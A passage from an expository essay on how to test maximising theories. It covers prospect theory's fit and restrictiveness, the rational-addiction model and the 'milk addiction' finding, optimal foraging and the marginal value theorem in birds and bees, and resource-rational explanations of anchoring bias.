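| α, γ and δ | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| γ and δ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Expected utility rules out much more, but it captures little of what people said. Freeing γ as well as α raises completeness from 0.18 to 0.84, so the curvature of the weights seems to describe something real. If γ and δ are already free, freeing α as well raises completeness by only 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. A new parameter can therefore improve a theory's fit without adding much to our understanding of people.

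In the published version, Fudenberg and colleagues also tested Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, which has two parameters. It is considerably more restrictive than prospect theory but only 27% complete. This suggests that disappointment isn't the main influence on people's valuations of simple gambles, though it doesn't refute Bell's explanation of the Allais paradox, because his theory is different from Gul's.

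The scores depend on the gambles and on how the invented data are drawn. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed the distribution they drew from, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. On gambles with three prizes, like Allais's B, it was 0.50. So prospect theory does rule out some patterns of choice, but its 95% fit to two-prize gambles is less impressive than it sounds.

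But nobody who uses prospect theory thinks every value of its parameters is equally likely. Einsiedler therefore scores theories with parameters drawn from earlier research, instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility keeps 85%, and disappointment aversion keeps 3%. With these parameters, prospect theory is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete. Some of that restrictiveness comes from Einsiedler's judgement about how widely the parameters vary, since a narrower range would have made the theory more restrictive.

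If its parameters are fixed beforehand, prospect theory also makes a definite prediction about Allais's questions. Einsiedler's ranges centre on an α of 0.7, a γ of about 0.73 and a δ of about 1.05. These values make u(100) only 0.32, so the theory predicts that a typical person will choose B and D. Conlisk's students chose A and D six times as often as B and C, and to explain this pattern a prospect theorist has to use different parameters. She could reasonably say that estimates from gambles over a few francs don't apply to hundreds of millions, but she would then have to say which estimates do.

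## Rational addiction, and the finding that milk is addictive

A prospect theorist who picks new parameters to fit Allais's questions is changing her assumptions about tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued against explaining behaviour this way. They said economists should assume that tastes stay the same over time and are much the same for everyone, and should explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and accumulated experience.

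Under this rule, an economist who sees Ruth buy an apple on Monday and a pear on Tuesday can't say that she has stopped liking apples. He can still say that apples became more expensive, that she was short of money, or that experience has changed what she gets out of a fruit. In Stigler and Becker's example, a practised listener gets more enjoyment from an hour of music than a beginner does, so she may listen more even if both value musical enjoyment equally. This is a large loophole, because an economist who can't observe someone's experience can always suppose that she has had whatever experience would explain her behaviour. The rule restricts him only if he says beforehand what counts as experience and how it affects choice.

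### An addict who plans ahead

Becker and Kevin Murphy did this for addiction in 1988. In their theory of rational addiction, past consumption of a good builds up a stock that wears off over time. A larger stock makes the next unit worth more to the addict. Before lighting a cigarette, she takes into account that it will harm her and make her want more later, and she smokes it only if the pleasure is worth it. She also sticks to her plans unless she learns something new.

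Economists use the word "addiction" broadly. *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior* (Grossman and Chaloupka, 1998) defines it as any case in which consuming more of a good in the past leads to consuming more of it now. According to *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status* (Reed, Liu and colleagues, 2022), economists have applied the theory of rational addiction to habits including coffee, theatre-going and driving.

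To get from the theory to something testable, suppose that a smoker's stock is simply what she smoked last year. Write cₜ for the amount she smokes in year t and pₜ for the price. Her utility that year is

a·cₜ − ½b·cₜ² + g·cₜcₜ₋₁ − h·cₜ₋₁ + the money she has left.

The first two terms are the pleasure of smoking, which grows more slowly the more she smokes. The third makes smoking more valuable if she smoked a lot last year, and the fourth is the harm from last year's smoking. She multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the following year's by β², and so on.

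Smoking a little more this year changes this year's utility by a − b·cₜ + g·cₜ₋₁ − pₜ per unit. It also changes next year's, which is worth β(g·cₜ₊₁ − h) to her now. If she is following her best plan, the two must add up to zero, since otherwise she could gain by smoking slightly more or slightly less. Rearranging gives

cₜ = constant + θcₜ₋₁ + βθcₜ₊₁ − φpₜ,

where θ is g/b and φ is 1/b. Next year's smoking appears in the equation because a cigarette now is a better investment, so to speak, if she expects to be smoking next year.

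According to the theory, the coefficients on past and future consumption should both be positive, the future one should be smaller, and the two should add up to less than 1. The coefficient on price should be negative. A smoker who ignores the future has a β of zero, so her future consumption should have no effect on how much she smokes now. Dividing the future coefficient by the past one gives the discount factor, β. If the past coefficient is 5/12 and the future one is 1/3, β is 0.8 and the smoker discounts the future at 25% a year.

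Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated the equation from cigarette sales and prices in American states between 1955 and 1985. Anything that makes people smoke more for several years running, such as a fashion, would raise past, present and future smoking together. So instead of actual past and future smoking, they used the amounts predicted from prices in other years. As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, this essentially tests whether people smoke less this year when the price goes up next year.

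People did, and the long-run response to a price change was almost twice the short-run response, as one would expect if smoking less this year weakens the desire to smoke next year. But the coefficients implied discount rates of between about 56% and 223% a year. Even the lowest is above the 40% or so that psychologists' experiments suggest, according to a review cited by Gruber and Köszegi.

Becker and his co-authors took the high rates to mean that their data couldn't give a precise estimate of the discount factor, not as evidence against the theory. This was reasonable, because small errors in the coefficients change their ratio a lot. Coefficients of 0.40 and 0.20 imply a discount rate of 100%, while 0.35 and 0.25 imply 40%. But if an implausible discount rate doesn't count against the theory, the test covers only the signs and rough sizes of the coefficients, which are much easier to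 get right by accident.

### Milk, eggs and oranges

In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same method to Canadian consumption of milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes. All three foods came out as rationally addictive, and milk as more addictive than cigarettes.

One reason is easy to see if we leave prices out. Suppose milk drinkers ignore how much they drank last year and will drink next year, but fashions in milk fade slowly, so that 90% of any rise in consumption remains a year later. Each year's consumption will then be close to the average of the years on either side. The equation that best predicts it from those two years gives each a coefficient of 0.497. Because both coefficients are positive and they add up to just under 1, these milk drinkers look like addicts who care about next year as much as this one.

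Using prices to predict past and future consumption is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if the fashion doesn't affect prices. If dairies charge more when milk is popular, next year's price partly reflects this year's fashion. Auld and Grootendorst tested the method on simulated consumers who weren't addicted to anything. It was likely to produce false evidence of addiction whenever consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. False evidence was also likely when researchers used more predictors than they needed or fixed some of the coefficients in advance, as they often did.

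The theory of rational addiction doesn't fit all behaviour. It says that rational addicts take future prices into account, and the simulated consumers ignored them. But the equation was a weak test, with little power to distinguish those consumers from rational addicts. The theory may therefore need only a better test, rather than the stronger assumptions that a theory fitting any behaviour would need before anyone could test it. In the meantime, the fact that cigarettes passed the old test is poor evidence that smokers plan ahead, since milk passed it too.

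The milk result is also slightly less absurd than it sounds. The harm from past smoking, h, affects only the constant in the equation, so we can't tell from the other coefficients whether a habit is harmful. "Milk is rationally addictive" means only that drinking milk gives people a taste for it and that they take this into account. People may well get used to having milk in their tea, but it is much harder to believe that they drink less milk this year because they expect it to cost more next year.

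### A different equation from the same theory

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, keep the theory but replace the equation. The original equation compares only neighbouring years, so it allows plans that no sensible smoker would make. Suppose again that the coefficients are 5/12 and 1/3, that prices are steady, and that a woman smokes 8 packets a year more than the level she would eventually settle at. The equation holds if the excess halves each year, from 8 to 4 to 2. It also holds if the excess is multiplied by 2.5 each year for ever, from 8 to 20 to 50 and so on, but only the first path can be her best plan.

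Dragone and Raggi therefore solve for the plan that settles down and estimate that directly:

cₜ = constant + ρcₜ₋₁ + γ₁pₜ₋₁ + γ₂pₜ + γ₃pₜ₊₁.

The equation no longer includes next year's consumption, but it does include next year's price. The theory implies that ρ is between 0 and 1, that γ₂ is negative, and that γ₃ is not zero. For someone who has a habit but doesn't look ahead, γ₃ should be zero. The table shows the estimates from the same Canadian data, with standard errors in brackets.

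| | Last year's consumption (ρ) | This year's price (γ₂) | Next year's price (γ₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is strongly habitual, but the effect of next year's price is statistically different from zero only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi conclude that cigarettes are rationally addictive and that the foods are not.

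The milk estimate is twice as large as the cigarette estimate, and it misses significance only because it is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for milk runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.62, so the data don't rule out a large effect of next year's price. A longer record could have given the same estimate with a smaller standard error, and milk would then have counted as rationally addictive again.

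That could happen because Dragone and Raggi accept a γ₃ of either sign as evidence of addiction. A negative γ₃ means that people cut down before a price rise, and a positive one could mean that they stock up, though hardly anyone stocks up on milk a year ahead. The theory supports a stricter test, since Gruber and Köszegi show that someone who sticks to her plans consumes less now in response to a future price rise if, and only if, the good is addictive. Under that test γ₃ has to be negative, so milk's positive estimate is evidence against addiction, however precise it is.

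Dragone and Raggi also tested their equation on simulated consumers, and its estimates of the effect of future prices were right on average for both addicts and non-addicts. But each simulated record was 500 periods long, while the Canadian records are annual and begin in the 1960s. Accuracy on average over long records doesn't guarantee that the method will classify a good correctly from a few decades of data.

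The new equation was an adjustment made after the old one had produced results that cast doubt on the theory, so it needed a test on other data. Reed and colleagues tested both equations on the monthly purchases of several thousand American households from 2013 to 2018. They found strong evidence of rational addiction to both sugary soda and low-fat milk with the old equation, but no strong evidence for either with the new one. When they analysed households individually, the old equation classed over 20% of them as addicted to each drink, while the new one gave significant evidence of addiction to soda in only 1.01%, a share small enough to be due to chance when thousands of households are tested.

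This supports Dragone and Raggi's claim that their equation avoids false positives. It doesn't show that the equation can detect real addiction, because a test that never detected addiction would give the same result for milk. The main evidence that the equation can detect it is still the cigarette result.

### Smokers who break their own plans

Even for cigarettes, the 1994 evidence of foresight was weak. Gruber and Köszegi point out that smokers could rarely have known next year's prices, since states enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. Taxes may instead have been rising in the states where smoking was falling fastest, which would make smokers appear to anticipate the increases. When Gruber and Köszegi used taxes instead of prices and allowed each state its own trend, the key result changed sign, and higher taxes next year were associated with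 *more* smoking this year.

For their own test, Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between a state's announcement of a tax rise and the day it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months. In California, which raised its tax from 10 to 35 cents in January 1989, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. People seem to have been stocking up, so sales can't show whether they were smoking less. Gruber and Köszegi therefore used birth records, which include how much each mother smokes. An announced tax that would raise prices by 10% was associated with about 1.8% less smoking before it took effect, and the result was similar when they allowed for state trends. Women who have just given birth aren't typical smokers, but this is much better evidence of foresight than the annual data.

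A smoker can look ahead without sticking to her plans, so evidence that smokers look ahead doesn't show that they are rational in Becker and Murphy's sense. Suppose a smoker gives everything that happens after today 0.6 times the weight of what happens today, and doesn't otherwise discount the future. On Sunday she thinks about a cigarette that would give her 10 units of pleasure on Monday and 14 units of harm on Tuesday. Both are in the future, so she compares 6 with 8.4 and decides not to smoke it. On Monday the pleasure is immediate, so she compares 10 with 8.4 and smokes it. Her formula for weighing the future never changes, which is arguably all that Stigler and Becker asked for, but her ranking of Monday's options reverses overnight.

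Gruber and Köszegi put preferences like these into Becker and Murphy's model. As long as the good is addictive enough, a smoker who knows she will break her plans still cuts down when she hears of a future price rise, because she expects to smoke less once the price goes up, which makes smoking now less worthwhile. Neither the 1994 test nor Gruber and Köszegi's can therefore distinguish her from a rational addict, although both could have shown that smokers don't look ahead at all.

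Other behaviour does help to separate the two. In one study of quitting, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit. A rational addict has no use for a device that only makes smoking more unpleasant, but someone who expects to break her plans might. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Becker and Murphy could reply that the students misjudged how hard quitting would be, but they would then have to assume that addicts have less foresight.

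The right level of cigarette tax depends on which model is correct. If smokers are rational addicts, the tax should cover only the harm that smoking does to other people. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that if smokers have even a modest tendency to break their own plans, the tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher. Price data could in principle distinguish the models, because the two kinds of smoker differ in how they respond to near and distant future price rises. But Gruber and Köszegi's estimate of the response over all the months before a tax rise was only 2.3 times its standard error, so they couldn't usefully split it by how far off the rise was. Reed and colleagues mention a later test by Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), which compared the rational model with one in which smokers don't realise that they will break their plans. The test used data on Russian smokers and didn't reject the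 rational model.

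## Animals as optimal foragers

Biologists apply maximising models to animals that probably don't plan. They reason that a bird that feeds more efficiently than its neighbours should leave more chicks, and if the difference is inherited, its way of feeding should spread. A biologist can therefore work out the best way to feed and expect animals to do roughly that.

To build a foraging model, a biologist chooses a decision, a currency and some constraints. The decision is something the animal controls, such as how long it stays in a bush. The currency, which serves as the utility function, is the quantity the animal supposedly maximises, such as energy gained per minute. The constraints are limits such as the distance between bushes. If the biologist picks the currency beforehand and measures the constraints, nothing is left to adjust, and the model predicts how many minutes the animal will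 stay. This is a riskier test than a GARP test, which doesn't predict what anyone will buy.

### When to leave a bush

Suppose a bird eats berries from bushes that are all alike. The longer it stays in a bush, the harder the remaining berries are to find, so that after T minutes it has eaten

g(T) = 10T/(T + 4)

berries. It gets five in the first four minutes but fewer than two in the next four. If the flight to the next bush takes τ minutes, the bird's average rate over the whole cycle is

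R(T) = g(T)/(T + τ).

Staying a moment longer raises this average if the bird is still finding berries faster than the average rate, and lowers it if the bird is finding them more slowly. The best time to leave is therefore when the two rates are equal:

g′(T) = g(T)/(T + τ).

According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time. If some patches are richer than others, the animal should leave them all at the same rate of gain, and so stay longer in the rich ones.

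For the berries, g′(T) is 40/(T + 4)², so the condition becomes

40/(T + 4)² = 10T/[(T + 4)(T + τ)].

Clearing the fractions gives 4(T + τ) = T(T + 4), which simplifies to T² = 4τ, so the best stay is the square root of four times the travel time. If the flight takes 9 minutes, the bird should stay for 6. It then gets 6 berries every 15 minutes, or 0.4 a minute, which is also the rate at which it is finding berries when it leaves. If the flight takes 16 minutes, it should stay for 8.

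The theorem predicts that longer journeys lead to longer stays, and it also predicts exactly how many minutes a stay should last. The first prediction is a weak test of the theorem, because a bird that just needed more rest after a longer flight would also stay longer.

The exact prediction is harder to match, partly because small mistakes barely reduce the bird's average rate. With a 9-minute flight, staying 9 minutes instead of 6 lowers the rate by only 4%, so natural selection would act only weakly against birds that did this. Leaving after 3 minutes lowers it by 11%, so a bird that is unsure of the best time should err on the side of staying longer.

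### Flies and great tits

*How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* notes that biologists have applied the theorem to more than food, including to when a virus should burst the cell it is multiplying in. Geoffrey Parker applied it to dung flies. For a male fly, the patch is a female, the stay is the time he spends mating with her, and the journey is the time he needs before he can start mating with another. The longer he mates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer than the last.

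According to Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, the male flies Parker timed in the field stopped about 14% sooner than the theorem predicted. It is hard to say whether this counts as a failure, because Parker gave no range of values. On the berry curve, a bird that left 14% too early would lose only about 0.5% of its berries.

In 1977 Richard Cowie tested great tits in an aviary where every patch started with the same amount of food but the travel time between patches varied. The birds' stays in patches were erratic, but exceeded the predicted length more often than they fell short of it. According to *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time* (Pierce and Ollason, 1987), Cowie had assumed that flying between patches used no more energy than searching in them. When he allowed for a difference, the stays no longer differed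 significantly from the predictions, and he concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason object that he should then have measured how much energy each activity used.

The berries show how much freedom this adjustment gives. Suppose flying uses d more berries' worth of energy per minute than searching does. The best stay is then the one that maximises

(g(T) − dτ)/(T + τ).

With a 9-minute flight, a d of 0.22 raises the best stay from 6 minutes to 8. A larger d gives a longer stay, and some value of d will fit any stay above 6 minutes. But d has to be the same at every distance. A biologist who picks 0.22 to explain the 8-minute stays must also predict stays of nearly 13 minutes when the flight takes 16, and the bird's actual stays may differ. So biologists can test this explanation without measuring the extra cost, though measuring it would be more direct.

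Like great tits, other animals often stay too long. Nonacs reviewed 26 studies that compared animals' stays with the theorem's exact predictions. The animals missed the prediction in 23 of them. They mostly stayed too long in 19 of those, mostly left too early in two, and did both about equally in the other two. Bluegill sunfish in ponds stayed between 4% and 157% too long on average. In one experiment, though, 11 of 12 starlings matched the prediction, and many studies have supported the loose predictions. But if the theorem were correct and the measurements merely imprecise, the animals should have left too early about as often as they stayed too long.

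### One story after another

In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had already complained about how biologists respond to such failures. They accused their colleagues of dividing an organism into separate traits and making up an adaptive story for each. If a trait turns out not to be the best possible, the biologist calls it a compromise between competing demands, so that even a failure counts as evidence of adaptation. If one story fails, the biologist replaces it with another. A great tit that stays too long in a patch might be saving energy, watching for hawks or learning about the patch. Any of these could be true, but a biologist who accepts whichever one fits will never have to consider that the bird isn't maximising anything.

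Queller (1995) admires the paper's rhetoric but thinks that several biologists have answered its arguments. Gray's *Faith and Foraging* makes a different attack. It traces the idea that organisms are exquisitely designed to Aristotle, Aquinas and the natural theologians, who took it as evidence of a creator. This history may explain the idea's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether great tits leave a patch when the theorem predicts.

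Pierce and Ollason have better arguments. Suppose a bird eats more slowly than it could because it keeps looking up for hawks. A biologist can say that feeding and keeping watch interfere with each other, so there is no reason to expect the bird to do either as well as possible. Or the biologist can say that the real activity is "foraging while avoiding predators", and that the bird does this as well as possible. Pierce and Ollason call this second explanation circular, because the biologist identifies the activity by looking for something that the bird maximises. They add that one can always find, in retrospect, some purpose for which the observed behaviour is optimal. A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour in the same way.

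Pierce and Ollason also criticise how biologists carried out the tests. Dunning's *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (1988) lists random search among the theorem's assumptions, yet some researchers tested models of random search on animals that search systematically. A failed prediction may then be due to the assumption about searching, and a successful one may be luck. Pierce and Ollason add that a biologist who looks for agreement has an incentive to collect poor data, because a small, noisy sample rarely differs significantly from any prediction.

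Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of the journal that Pierce and Ollason were attacking a straw man, but they agreed with some of the points about particular tests towards the end of the list.

### What the tests are about

The best-known reply came from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. According to Pierce and Ollason, he accepted in 1978 that biologists have to assume optimality, and said that they test instead whether a behaviour serves a particular function. In 1990 he and Parker defended optimality models as a way to test ideas about the constraints on evolution, not to show that natural selection produces the best possible animals. Steven Landsburg had treated utility maximisation in the same way when he studied British consumers, and some psychologists make a similar assumption about human thinking.

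According to Orzack and Sober's *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism* (1994), biologists make the assumption because they think natural selection will overcome any genetic or developmental obstacle to improving a trait that matters enough. But this claim about evolution could be wrong, and foraging tests that take it for granted can't support it. Pierce and Ollason conclude that there can be no evidence for optimal foraging. Their conclusion follows if Parker and Maynard Smith are right about what the tests are for, and in that case Cowie shouldn't have concluded that his birds foraged optimally.

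The reply is still a good one, because the claim that great tits maximise energy per minute, and that flying takes no more energy than searching, can be false even if we assume optimality. If it is false, the biologist has to propose a new currency or constraint, which can also be false. The reply works only if somebody checks that proposal against something other than the data that prompted it. Researchers working on honeybees did this check, but Cowie didn't.

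### Bees that leave before they are full

A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, a kind of internal bag. If the flowers never run dry, her rate of gain never falls, and a simple model of rate maximisation implies that she should fill the crop before leaving. Bees often leave with it partly empty. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, suggested that this is because a heavier load makes flying more expensive, and compared two possible currencies:

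net rate = (energy collected − energy spent)/time

efficiency = (energy collected − energy spent)/energy spent.

Net rate of energy gain and energy efficiency can favour different trips. Suppose a bee collects 100 joules on a short trip, spends 10 and takes 5 minutes, while on a long trip she collects 220, spends 30 and takes 10 minutes. The long trip has the higher net rate, at 19 joules a minute against 18. The short trip is more efficient, with a net gain of 9 joules for each joule spent, against about 6 on the long trip.

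Schmid-Hempel and his co-authors trained 12 bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. They refilled each flower with a drop of sugar solution after every visit, and used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next one. The average flight time between flowers ranged from about 4 to 50 seconds, depending on the bee. At 20 seconds, a bee that maximises her net rate should go home after 55 flower visits, which roughly fill her crop, while one that maximises efficiency should go home after 19.

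The bees' visits differed significantly from the predictions for net rate but not from those for efficiency, although efficiency fitted less well when the flights between flowers were long. The researchers took their figures for energy use from earlier measurements, and efficiency still fitted better when they doubled or halved these figures.

They also had an explanation for why bees would maximise efficiency. A worker seems to wear out after a certain amount of flying, so she may bring home more nectar over her life if she gets more from each joule she spends. But Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) admitted in *Central-place foraging in honey bees* that this explanation was post hoc, so they tried the model on a different experiment. Josué Núñez had varied the flow of nectar and the distance to the hive (100 to 2,000 metres). His bees filled their crops more when the nectar flowed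 faster and when they had further to fly.

Both currencies predicted these trends, and each could match the actual loads if the researchers chose a suitable value for the extra energy a bee uses when she carries more. Net rate fitted only with a value higher than physiological measurements allowed, while efficiency fitted with values within that limit. But efficiency also implied that bees should fill their crops at every distance when nectar flows fast, and bees flying 600 metres or less did not fill theirs.

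This was a much better check than Cowie's, because measurements of bees' bodies limited what the researchers could assume about how much energy bees use. It was not quite a prediction, though, because the 1985 paper cites Núñez's results, which he had published in 1982. The researchers also chose the energy use that made efficiency fit best, within the limit set by the measurements.

Later measurements cast doubt on the assumption about energy use. In *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, Moffatt measured how much carbon dioxide bees gave off while collecting sugar solution from a feeder. Each time the flow of sugar doubled, their metabolic rate rose by about 18% and they left with about 25% more in their crops. Bees carrying the same load also used more energy when the flow was faster, so heavier loads alone can't explain the increase. When the flow was slow, their metabolic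 rate stayed constant during a visit, even as their crops filled. Moffatt concluded that the weight a bee carries doesn't determine how much energy she uses, and that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support". On this view, bees go home early to exchange information at the hive, as Núñez had suggested.

Pierce and Ollason argued that the only way to find out which features of the environment matter to an animal is to observe its behaviour. Moffatt's measurements show that a biologist can at least check a constraint without using the behaviour the model is meant to explain, because carbon dioxide output is separate from the decision about when to leave. The measurements also show that such a check can count against a successful model. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) observe that recent work on foraging bees had still usually assumed efficiency, although researchers typically thought the rate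 of gain mattered too.

### Why animals stay too long

Nobody has settled why so many animals stay in a patch longer than the theorem predicts. Nonacs thinks the theorem leaves out danger and hunger, and he simulated foragers that had to avoid being eaten as well as find food. Predators lay hidden in some patches, so the longer a forager had fed safely in a patch, the more likely the patch was to be safe. Each move to a new patch carried a 5% risk of death, so the best strategy was to stay longer than the theorem predicts.

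The simulation's more useful prediction is that feeding an animal beforehand should make it stay longer in a patch, because a well-fed animal has less to gain from hurrying to the next one. Blue jays in one of the experiments that Nonacs reviewed did overstay more after a meal, but that experiment came before his simulation, so it can't serve as a fresh test.

Hunger might also explain why the rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* overstayed on average in every condition. The best stay was 89 seconds when the journey between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' early visits were close to the best length or shorter, but their visits grew longer during a session, in some conditions to nearly twice the best length. If the rats had only been learning how long to stay, they should have stopped lengthening their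 visits at the best length. They may have slowed down because they were getting full, but a biologist would have to vary their hunger separately to find out.

*Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* offers a more general explanation for overstaying, that rats were "optimizing more than food earnings". They might also have been avoiding danger or learning about their surroundings. Gould and Lewontin's objection applies to this explanation on its own, because some mixture of goals will fit almost any length of stay. But the paper also calls for experiments that vary food together with other things a rat might care about, and these could show that a particular mixture is wrong.

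Another approach keeps food as the only goal and supposes that the animal misjudges its situation. One of the models in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem* replaces the true travel time and the true rate at which a patch runs down with the values the animal perceives. The researchers estimate these values from the stays they are trying to explain. On the berry curve, a bird that stays 12 minutes when the flight takes 9 would be staying the optimal time if it perceived the flight as taking 36, and any other stay would also be optimal for some perceived travel time. But if the bird always perceives flights as four times longer than they are, it should stay 16 minutes when the flight takes 16, and a biologist can make that prediction before moving the bushes to test it.

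## Human cognition as the best use of limited resources

A bird that always overestimates its flights can still make the best use of what it perceives. Psychologists have similarly explained many human errors as the best a limited mind can do.

The approach grew out of rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes how it works. A researcher specifies what a mental ability is for, models the environment it is adapted to, assumes as few limits on computation as possible, and works out the best behaviour. She then compares that behaviour with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, she revises the assumptions and tries again, the step that worries critics.

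The best behaviour usually involves Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Suppose 0.5% of the 30-year-old men in some town have lung cancer, 80% of those with cancer have a cough, and 20% of all the men have one. The probability that a man with a cough has cancer is then

0.005 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.02.

The 0.005 is the prior, the probability before anyone hears the cough. The 0.8 is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. How a doctor should respond to a 2% chance of cancer also depends on her utilities, such as how bad an unnecessary operation would be. A Bayesian model of behaviour therefore has three parts that a researcher can get wrong or adjust.

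Exact Bayesian reasoning about an everyday situation with hundreds of variables could take longer than a lifetime. Resource-rational analysis therefore looks for the best procedure that a brain can actually carry out:

h* = the procedure h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

Here H is the set of feasible procedures, E is the expected value, and the cost is what the person gives up by spending time and effort on this problem instead of others. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already, often by settling on a simple rule of thumb, so people don't have to solve it in their heads.

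*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this makes the cost of thinking part of the utility function. A psychologist free to choose any cost can therefore make any amount of thinking look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths guard against this by allowing the analysis to fail. Once researchers have modelled the constraints as accurately as the evidence allows, they may stop and accept that people do substantially worse than the model.

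### Guessing when the bus will leave

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People then gave higher estimates of the percentage when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from a number, the anchor, and don't adjust it enough.

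*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) argues that it can be rational to stop adjusting away from an anchor early. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly imagines a random change to her current estimate. She accepts the change if it makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes even if it doesn't. After enough adjustments the anchor no longer matters, but each adjustment takes time and removes less error than the last.

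Suppose, as a simplification, that anchors are usually 16 minutes from the right answer, each adjustment halves the gap, and a person loses 10 points for each minute of error. The first adjustment saves her 80 points, the second 40, the third 20 and the fourth 10. If she loses 15 points for each adjustment, she should make three and accept an error of 2 minutes. If she loses 30 for each adjustment, she should make only two. If she still loses 15 for each adjustment but 20 for each minute of error, she should make four. Since she doesn't know how far off any particular anchor is, she makes the same number of adjustments each time, and the remaining error is proportional to the original gap.

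The researchers chose the random adjustments because statisticians and computer scientists use a similar method, and they assumed that the cost rises in proportion to the number of steps. The model explains ten known findings about anchoring. People adjust less when they are drunk or in a hurry, for example, and experts are less biased. But the researchers knew these findings when they built the model, and an earlier version by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) was also tested on published data.

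Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, then ran two new experiments. Participants saw ten examples of when a bus had left, and then predicted when a passenger who reached the stop at a given time would leave. Depending on the condition, they lost either nothing or 30 points for each second they took, and either nothing or 10 points for each unit of error. The researchers predicted beforehand that people would adjust less when they lost points for time, and more when they lost points for errors.

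They measured adjustment by fitting a straight line to each participant's predictions. Someone who starts from an anchor of 7.5 minutes and adjusts 40% of the way to a true delay of 17.5 minutes will predict 11.5 minutes. The slope of the line is her relative adjustment, here 40%, and the line also gives her anchor. They therefore fitted both quantities to the data, while the model predicted how the slope would change between conditions. In the first experiment, people came up with their own anchors. In the second, they first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The table shows the average relative adjustments.

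| | Errors free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Own anchor, time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own anchor, time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Stated anchor, time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Stated anchor, time costs points | 24.5% | 32.0% |

Both predictions were correct in both experiments, but they are weak tests of optimality because almost anyone would expect people to hurry when delays have serious consequences and take care when errors do.

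The model also implies that when people lose points for time but not for errors, they should click immediately and not adjust at all, because that earns the most. People still adjusted by 19.6% and 24.5%, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. Perhaps they liked being right, especially as 100 points were worth only a cent in the first experiment. But then the researchers would need to add the pleasure of being right to the utility function, and nobody had measured it.

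The slopes also don't show that people anchored. A computer drew each departure time at random from those still possible, so even a perfect forecaster would have overestimated the shortest delays and underestimated the longest. An adjustment of 40% therefore isn't necessarily too small. This effect can't explain the differences between conditions, because the researchers randomised which bus timings went with which costs.

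The second experiment gives better evidence of anchoring, since people predicted delays of 10.0 minutes on average after an early anchor and 12.1 after a late one. But if the buses were twenty minutes apart, as in the researchers' example, the stated anchors were delays of 3 and 23 minutes, while the fitted ones were 9.7 and 12.7. The stated times clearly influenced people, but most people probably didn't start from them and adjust. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast way of thinking and a slow one.

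### Just-so stories

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis accuse Bayesian modellers of choosing priors, likelihoods and utilities to fit results they already have. Gould and Lewontin had made much the same complaint about biologists.

Their example of a convenient prior concerns speed. Objects seem to move more slowly when they stand out less from the background, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and two colleagues explained this by supposing that people expect things to move slowly, and rely more on that expectation when they can't see well. They admitted they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that faint objects moving fast can seem faster than they are. Two Bayesian modellers replied that a prior which rises again at high speeds could fit that finding too.

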